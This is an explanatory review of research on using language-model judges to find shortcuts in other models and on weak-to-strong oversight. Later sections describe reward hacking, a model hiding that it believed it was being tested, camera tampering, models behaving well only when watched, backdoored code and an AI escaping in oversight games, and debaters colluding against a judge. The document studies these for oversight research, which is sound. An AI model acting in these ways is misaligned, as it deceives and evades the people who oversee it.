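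One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a film review that begins with "It" and is full of typos. The attribute is whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model.

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an initial vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0, because both have correct spelling.

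The method's limits are easier to see in symbols. Let a be the true effect of the attribute and u the contribution of incidental features in the original, such as its typing errors. Let s₁ be the contribution of incidental features after a rewrite that adds the attribute, and s₀ the same after a rewrite that removes it. If all these contributions simply add up, a reply that starts with the attribute gives

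one rewrite: a + u − s₀

two rewrites: a + s₁ − s₀.

In the example, a = 0, u = −2 and s₁ = s₀ = 0. The double rewrite gives the right answer whenever s₁ and s₀ are equal on average, which requires the rewriter to have the same tendencies in both directions.

That assumption can fail. Suppose a formal tone is worth 0.5 points, but the rewriter also adds a reassuring detail worth 0.8 whenever it makes a text more formal. Two rewrites then give an estimate of 0.5 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.3 instead of 0.5. Some of the formal-tone edits in the loan experiment had this kind of flaw, which a second rewrite would not have corrected.

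The contributions may also interact rather than simply add together. If a reward model penalises a casual tone only in replies with typing errors, and the rewriter corrects every error, the method will find no effect, even though the tone still lowers the scores of ordinary replies that contain errors. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average if both assumptions hold, but they claim only that the proof shows imperfect rewrites can work in principle.

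Their experiments are better evidence that the method is useful. In reviews that began with a vowel, the researchers added typing errors to a growing share of the words. The estimated effect of the vowel grew more negative with one rewrite but stayed near zero with two. A second experiment tested whether length affects a sentiment classifier. Even one rewrite came close to the expected answer of zero, though its error grew as the researchers made a larger share of the long reviews positive. The estimate from two rewrites again stayed steady. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

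The choice of method also changes the conclusions about real reward models. When Reber and colleagues compared existing replies with and without an attribute, the effect of length looked much larger than it did with double rewriting. They suggest that much of the apparent length bias comes from the evaluation data. One reward model designed to reduce biases such as length had improved less than it appeared to in the simple comparison, and may have started to penalise complexity.

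Arcuschin and colleagues get part of this benefit because they compare two edited versions of each application, so changes common to both edits cancel out. Ravuru and Srivastava compare an edited text with the original, so their measured effect includes any tidying by GPT-4o. The tidying seems to have little effect on BERT, but it is more likely to affect a reward model.

Checking the edits with another language model helps, but the checker makes mistakes too. On 1,350 sentence pairs from a dataset selected for human disagreement, Ravuru and Srivastava's checker, Qwen3-32B, matched the majority answer 80.3% of the time, though typical pairs should be easier.

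### Can a model find the smallest change?

Language models also struggle to find the smallest edit to an input that would change their own decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on three simple prediction tasks. In one, the model predicts from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task has fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every input and find the nearest one with the opposite answer. They then asked the model to edit an input so that its own answer would change.

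The models usually changed the decision when they weren't told to keep the edit small, but they edited more than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 set the area and the numbers of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms to their maximums in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to alter the decision. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of edits were the smallest that would work.

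An edit that changes every feature doesn't show which one mattered, and if the edit is too small, the model can seem to ignore a feature it uses. These models had to predict their own decisions, which is harder than changing a name on someone else's résumé, so the error rates do not carry over to other rewriting tasks. But the results are a good reason to run the target model on every edited input instead of asking a language model what would happen.

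*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits were more likely to change the models' own decisions and more often targeted the evidence that people would pick out. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with general ability. The newer study also found that a prompt based on rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human choices, but less likely to change the decision. A judge that scores edits by how sensible they look could therefore rate the less informative ones higher.

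### Mistakes that judge and target share

Suppose a judge and a loan model both learned from text in which reliable people write formally. The loan model favours formal applications, and the judge rates this as reasonable because it has the same association. Even a perfect edit to an application's tone cannot reveal the error, because it shows only that tone affects the decision. The earlier objection that language models recite memorised causal facts applies here because two models can memorise the same falsehood.

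Asking the judge how confident it is may not help. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created profiles of 20,000 fictional people and controlled how strongly surnames predicted attributes such as birth city. They tried to detect invented answers from signals such as the model's uncertainty. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most did poorly when the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time. They also tested GPT-5 and other large models on factual questions. These models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the names in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. Asking one judge the same question ten times is therefore a weak check on a bias it learned from its training text.

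A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

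Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is seldom true of exam questions, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to share an error. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions or the answer key rather than from similarities between the models. Whatever the cause, the practical effect is the same for a judge without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept the wrong answers they would have given.

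Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this effect with nine judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their similarity measure resembles Cohen's kappa but adjusts for each model's accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

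A majority vote corrects fewer errors when the judges share a blind spot. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead come from a blind spot common to all three, covering 10% of cases, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring that figure below 10%.

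Real panels can do worse than their best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not show which one to believe. (Including weaker models also drags a vote down.)

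### Preference leakage

A judge can also share features with a target because one model helped to train the other. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for the inflated score a target gets when the judge is related to the model that wrote the target's training data. The judge and that model may be the same, they may belong to the same family, or one may have been trained from the other or on its output. The target picks up the style, format and wording of the model that wrote its data, and a related judge then rewards them.

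Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged contests between the students. To measure leakage, the researchers compared the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average of the rates it got from both students' teachers. If a student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the average is 50% and the excess is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The leakage score averages this excess over the two students in a contest. The table shows the scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

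| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.0% |

A score of 37.1% means judges gave their own students roughly twice the win rate the other judge gave them. The scores near zero could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students fairly, or that their preferences are so similar that each favored both students for the same poor reasons. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only the disagreement between judges.

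Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to write their edits and a Qwen model to check them, partly to avoid this problem. In Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline, the proposer, the editor and both checkers all came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models all miss the same bias, the pipeline could overlook it in all seven targets. Using models from different companies is sensible but does not guarantee independence, since Kim and colleagues measured agreement even across companies.

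### People miss shortcuts too

Even imperfect language models could improve on what people manage without them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only some participants knew to look for one. The table gives the median recommendation for the faulty classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

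| Help provided | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but participants clearly rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had been warned and could see scores for named concepts. Those scores require someone to name the shortcut first, which a proposer could do. Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps often highlighted a planted tag when the classifier did not rely on it, so explanations can cause false alarms.

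People may also see a shortcut and not object to it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants pictures of people near railway tracks, with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each scene was dangerous. To explain the verdict, they also showed five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five shared the original's background, this suggested that the AI used the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on new scenes.

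Participants gave higher ratings when the five pictures matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks (60.1 out of 100, compared with 48.5 when distance varied). The average was 55.0 when the background matched and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants (67.8%) had no clear preference about the background, while 23.7% preferred it to stay the same and 8.5% preferred it to vary. A language model might have helped many of them by prompting them to consider whether the background could make the scene dangerous.

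These studies do not compare people with language models on the same task. They tested mostly non-specialists, who had to find or interpret a shortcut, whereas many of the judges in earlier sections only had to assess a feature already described to them. The results support using language models to suggest what to look for, but do not show that the models' final verdicts are better than an expert's.

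### When the task itself is in dispute

The railway study also shows that the right verdict can depend on the setting. All its pictures came from one testing facility, where the background was irrelevant, and a judge that said so would be right about the experiment. Müller and Klausing note that on real railways the surroundings help to predict danger and train drivers draw conclusions from them, so the same verdict could be wrong there.

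Experts can sometimes settle whether a signal is spurious. Adebayo and colleagues say that this decision ultimately takes domain knowledge, and a radiologist can explain how a hospital tag relates to a patient's bones. In other cases, people agree on the facts but disagree about the aim. Whether a university should consider an applicant's background depends on what admission is for, which more knowledge of cause and effect will not settle.

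*JudgeProfile* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that grade replies. Even if a judge identifies every attribute of a reply correctly, someone still has to decide whose standards it should apply. The paper recommends stating which attributes should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. Its method represents a judge's priorities as one set of weights, which is easy to inspect but cannot express a priority that changes with the question. Training on the full data worked better for three of the four judges, possibly because of this limitation.

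For shortcut detection, the equivalent is a precise description of the task. A developer could ask twice whether the railway background is a shortcut, first for a system that will stay at the testing facility and then for one that will run on any line. If the verdicts differ, the developer has to decide which system to build before the background can be called a shortcut. A vote among judges would hide that choice, especially if all the verdicts were based on the same assumed purpose.

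## Whether the approach can oversee stronger models

If a model is better at a task than every available judge, no judge can check its answers by doing the task. Causal common sense may still help, because rejecting a bad reason can be easier than finding the right answer. Someone who can't diagnose arthritis from an X-ray can still see that a hospital tag is not part of the knee. Similarly, a weaker judge might discover that a stronger model relies on a shortcut without knowing which of its answers are wrong. This would be a form of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models.

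The hope rests on four premises:

1. Someone can find the features that the stronger model relies on.
2. The descriptions of those features are true.
3. The judge can recognise from a description that a feature is irrelevant to the task.
4. An experiment can check the result without a set of correct answers.

Errors compound across the steps. If finding, describing and judging each succeed for 80% of shortcuts, independently of one another, the judge flags about 51% of them (0.8³).

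Without knowing the correct answers, researchers can still test whether a model relies on a feature by switching it off and seeing whether the output changes. But they need the correct answers to tell whether the change improved the model. Marks and colleagues could check this with biographies of male nurses and female professors, whose professions were known. No comparable test set exists for questions that no expert can answer.

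### How strong the judges have been

Most of the evidence comes from strong models examining weak ones.

| Study | Proposer or judge | Target | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | GPT-4o | BERT and RoBERTa | Proposer |
| Koebler and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Small image classifiers | Judge |
| Zhang and colleagues, on personality features | Qwen3-235B | A language model with 8 billion parameters | Judge |
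| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Seven graders with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Proposer |
| Wang and colleagues, on reward models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Skywork-V2-8B | Judge |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | o3, with other OpenAI models as checkers | Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 | About equal for the strongest targets |

Cost explains some of this. Lai and colleagues chose small open models because running their whole search on closed ones would have been too expensive. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little, as long as the judge was capable enough and shared human values. That is reasonable when a frontier model is judging triple spaces, but it assumes the judge is capable enough, which a weaker judge might not be.

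The hiring and loan study comes closest to using one model to examine another of equal ability, but it doesn't test whether the approach can oversee stronger models either. Its proposer mostly found biases about gender and ethnicity, which a much weaker model could have suggested. The pipeline also left the user to decide whether relying on a feature was legitimate.

JudgeBench-Pro provides slight evidence that weaker models could help oversee stronger ones, because biases found in a very small grader also misled much larger ones. But the researchers already knew which answer in each pair was right.

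### Why larger models seemed to have fewer biases

BiasScope found 48 biases in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 in Qwen2.5-14B. Lai and colleagues take this to mean that stronger graders are more stable and less affected by bias. But the teacher model that searched for the biases had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest target and about 5 times as many as the largest. The drop could also occur because a teacher finds fewer flaws in models closer to its own ability.

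The count certainly depends on who is searching. The table shows how many biases three teachers found in the same two targets.

| Teacher | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 17 |

The number of biases found also depends on the amount of data. In a single round of search on Mistral-7B, BiasScope found 12 biases with a quarter of one dataset and 27 with all of it. BiasScope also uses only the grader's mistakes, so a more accurate grader leaves the teacher fewer examples to analyze. The larger Qwen models may have been less biased than the small one, but the falling count is poor evidence of that.

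An experiment with planted biases could separate the two readings. Researchers would train the same set of biases into graders of several sizes and adjust the training until each bias shifted the verdicts equally in every grader. Teachers of several sizes, including some smaller than their targets, would then search for the biases, each with the same number of mistakes to read. The share of planted biases that a teacher finds gives a rough correction for the natural ones it misses. In this example the counts are real and the shares are invented:

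| | 1.5B grader | 14B grader, if it is less biased | 14B grader, if the teacher misses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural biases found | 48 | 19 | 19 |
| Share of planted biases found | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Estimated natural biases | 60 | 24 | 59 |

The planted biases should include some unusual ones, since any teacher can predict that a grader favors long answers. The search would also need a stricter test than BiasScope's, or the correction would multiply false alarms along with real biases.

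### Two classifiers that give the same answers

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, has made the most developed argument for judging a strong model by its internal features. According to his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme, the team he leads at Anthropic aims to oversee AI systems by checking whether their internal processes look suspicious, rather than whether their outputs look good.

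Developers train models to get high scores from human evaluators, but a high score does not guarantee a good model. In Marks's example, an AI guards a diamond and is scored on whether the diamond appears on a camera. Tampering with the camera earns the same score as protecting the diamond. Another model might behave well only when it expects someone to check. Marks therefore starts from the pessimistic assumption that evaluators can't tell a good model from a bad one by their outputs alone.

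He turns this into a problem about two classifiers, G (good) and B (bad). Let D be all the cases the task covers, and let A be the part of D that people can label. Then

G(x) = B(x) for every x in A,

but G is more accurate than B on D as a whole. An investigator gets inputs from A and the internal activity of both classifiers, and has to work out which one is G. In an easier version, the investigator also gets inputs on which the two disagree, but not the correct labels.

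Marks proposes examining the features of both classifiers, as in SHIFT, and choosing the classifier with fewer suspicious features. The biography experiment was a successful test of a simple case, in which A consisted of biographies of male professors and female nurses. There was only one classifier to examine, which if anything made the task harder.

That result is open to doubt because the autoencoders were trained on general text, which includes male nurses, so the descriptions may have drawn on examples outside A. Marks thinks the researchers could have interpreted the features nearly as well without those examples. They could have recognised a feature that responds only to female pronouns from the biographies in A. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds only to female pronouns referring to nurses, but he thinks a network is unlikely to learn such a feature.

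Marks expects the method to fail on a harder case. Suppose G labels statements by whether they are true, and B labels them by whether clever people believe them. The two agree on everything people can check reliably. The investigator would then have to distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "true according to clever people", which may be just as hard as judging the answers. A judge could wrongly prefer B, because "experts agree with this" looks like a sensible reason to call a statement true, whereas G might rely on something no expert has thought of.

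He is more hopeful about the diamond example. A classifier that predicts what the camera shows has to represent the camera in every case, and a judge might notice that. But a good classifier could also use the camera as evidence of where the diamond is. The judge would have to find out whether the classifier still relies on the image when someone has covered the lens, which a feature labelled "camera" would not show.

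Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour to convince people. Suspicious reasoning read from a model's internal activity could be enough if it also predicted what the model did. That requirement is hard to meet in the pessimistic case, where the only behaviour people can evaluate looks fine. But where bad behaviour is easy to produce and detect, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* suggests that methods based on a model's internals are unlikely to beat ordinary training. A judge of internal features would therefore add the most where its verdicts are hardest to confirm.

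### Finding and describing a stronger model's features

Researchers disagree about how interpretable large networks are. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the individual neurons in a very small language model. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. He blames the earlier confusion on weak tools and the design of older networks. In one old image network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same network size and training data. The essay is informal, and he calls its thesis a working hypothesis. If he is right, finding features may get no harder as models grow.

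Some features can be detected without a full description. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers built probes, small classifiers that read internal activity, to detect reward hacking as it happens. This supports the premise that investigators can find a strong model's suspicious features, at least when they know what to look for. But a probe can learn a shortcut of its own, as Quan and colleagues' text-based detector did.

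To oversee a stronger model, a weaker judge needs a description of what the model is doing as well as a warning that something may be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model. One learns to turn a list of the model's internal numbers, h, into text, and the other learns to turn that text back into numbers, h′. Training rewards the pair for bringing h′ close to h, so the text has to carry information about h. These texts revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Investigator agents with this tool also audited a deliberately misaligned model better than agents with other tools.

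The describer is as capable as the target, so the judge does not have to understand the raw numbers. But the training does not directly reward texts for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could start using a word in a private sense that helps them reconstruct the numbers but misleads everyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and a judge who saw only the texts would need someone to run similar checks.

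Another approach is to have the target model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have different behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all of them state what they learned. The add-on also worked on models trained in very different ways and set a new best result on an existing auditing benchmark. But it was trained on behaviours that researchers had chosen and could name, so success on those does not show that it would make a model report a behaviour nobody has a name for.

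*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Turning internal activity into text is proving more practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

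Lindsey also explains that the need is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge that reads only what a strong model writes will therefore miss more of what influenced the model.

### When a good feature looks wrong

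A weaker judge may understand little of even a true description, because a stronger model may use concepts that people have never needed and so never named. There is a hint of this in Fein and colleagues' reward models, which scored a reply higher the more it resembled the writing of particular language models. A describer could approximate such a concept with a paragraph of text, but the judge would then be assessing the approximation.

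A legitimate feature can also look like a shortcut. For example, a model that predicts heart disease from photographs of the eye might rely on a faint pattern in the blood vessels. If no doctor has described the pattern, a cautious judge may mistake it for a camera artifact.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of legitimate features the judge doesn't understand. Suppose 1,000 features influence a model and 50 of them are shortcuts. The judge flags 90% of the shortcuts, 2% of the legitimate features it understands and 70% of the legitimate features it doesn't.

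| Legitimate features the judge doesn't understand | Shortcuts flagged | Legitimate features flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 100 | 45 | 87 | 34% |
| 400 | 45 | 291 | 13% |

The judge recognises shortcuts equally well in every row. But in the last row, switching off everything it flagged would remove most of the model's knowledge that the judge lacks. Instructing the judge to accept anything it can't interpret would avoid this, but would also let through every shortcut with an unfamiliar description.

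Outside evidence can sometimes settle questions that the judge can't. If the blood-vessel pattern still predicts heart disease in hospitals with different cameras, it is less likely to be a trace of the camera. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, and a computer can check a proof, even if the judge couldn't have produced either. For many other tasks, such as advice on long-term policy, the answers may come too late to be useful.

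### Training against the judge

Everything so far treats the target's features as fixed. Once a developer uses the judge's verdicts in training, the target can also improve its score by relying on shortcuts the judge doesn't notice. A classifier penalised for using female pronouns could still infer gender from many weaker clues, such as first names, hobbies and former schools. The judge might well accept the use of former schools, because education seems relevant to someone's profession.

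This can happen without the model intending it, and even if the developer only rejects models that fail. Suppose that 80 of 100 training runs produce a model with a shortcut, and the judge catches 90% of those. It accepts the 20 clean models and 8 others, so 29% of the accepted models have a shortcut, down from 80%. Asking the same judge about the accepted models again would reveal nothing new, because the remaining shortcuts are the ones it misses. If training also made the shortcuts look more harmless, so that the judge caught only half, it would accept 40 models with shortcuts along with the 20 clean ones.

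Lamparth and colleagues' chatbot became more confident when a penalty made it write less. This may be a case where training against one flaw made another worse. As a precaution, developers can keep some judges and tests out of training and use them only at the end. The results stay informative as long as the developers don't keep retraining the model until it passes.

### Weaker judges in games and debates

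Researchers have measured weak-to-strong oversight directly, though on tasks other than finding shortcuts. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score)/400)).

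The guard has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, and about 9% when its score is 400 points lower. Each model also has a general score, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers fitted a curve for how skill in each game rises with this general score, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general score is 400 points higher.

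| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next supervisor. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall success rate of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The estimated success rates fell further against still stronger models. A chain of shortcut judges would have the same weakness, and a blind spot shared by neighbouring models could persist through the whole chain.

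Backdoor Code is the closest of these games to looking for a hidden shortcut. More capable opponents won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the guard than those from weaker models. This is mildly encouraging about concealment, although people could often spot these backdoors easily. In most of the debate tests, the results depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. These debates assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

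*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines more closely when a critic helps. A strong model answers a programming or logic problem and defends its answer. A critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

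| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

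The results depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked what the critic said. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain them, since it is almost the same in the first two rows, yet the critic helped in only one of them (by 7.3 points with a simpler prompt). In the two pairings without a clear gain, the judges checked much less after reading a critique and treated its objection as evidence in itself. In the other three, the critic reduced how often the judge accepted a wrong answer by 7 to 10 points. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

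Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It suggests how a strong critic and a weaker judge could divide the work of finding shortcuts. The critic could claim that a model relies on a scanner mark, and the judge could have the mark edited out and see whether the model's answer changes. That test would be as concrete as running a program on an input that should break it. If the critic instead claims that an unfamiliar pattern has no bearing on the disease, the judge has no such test and may have to trust the critic.
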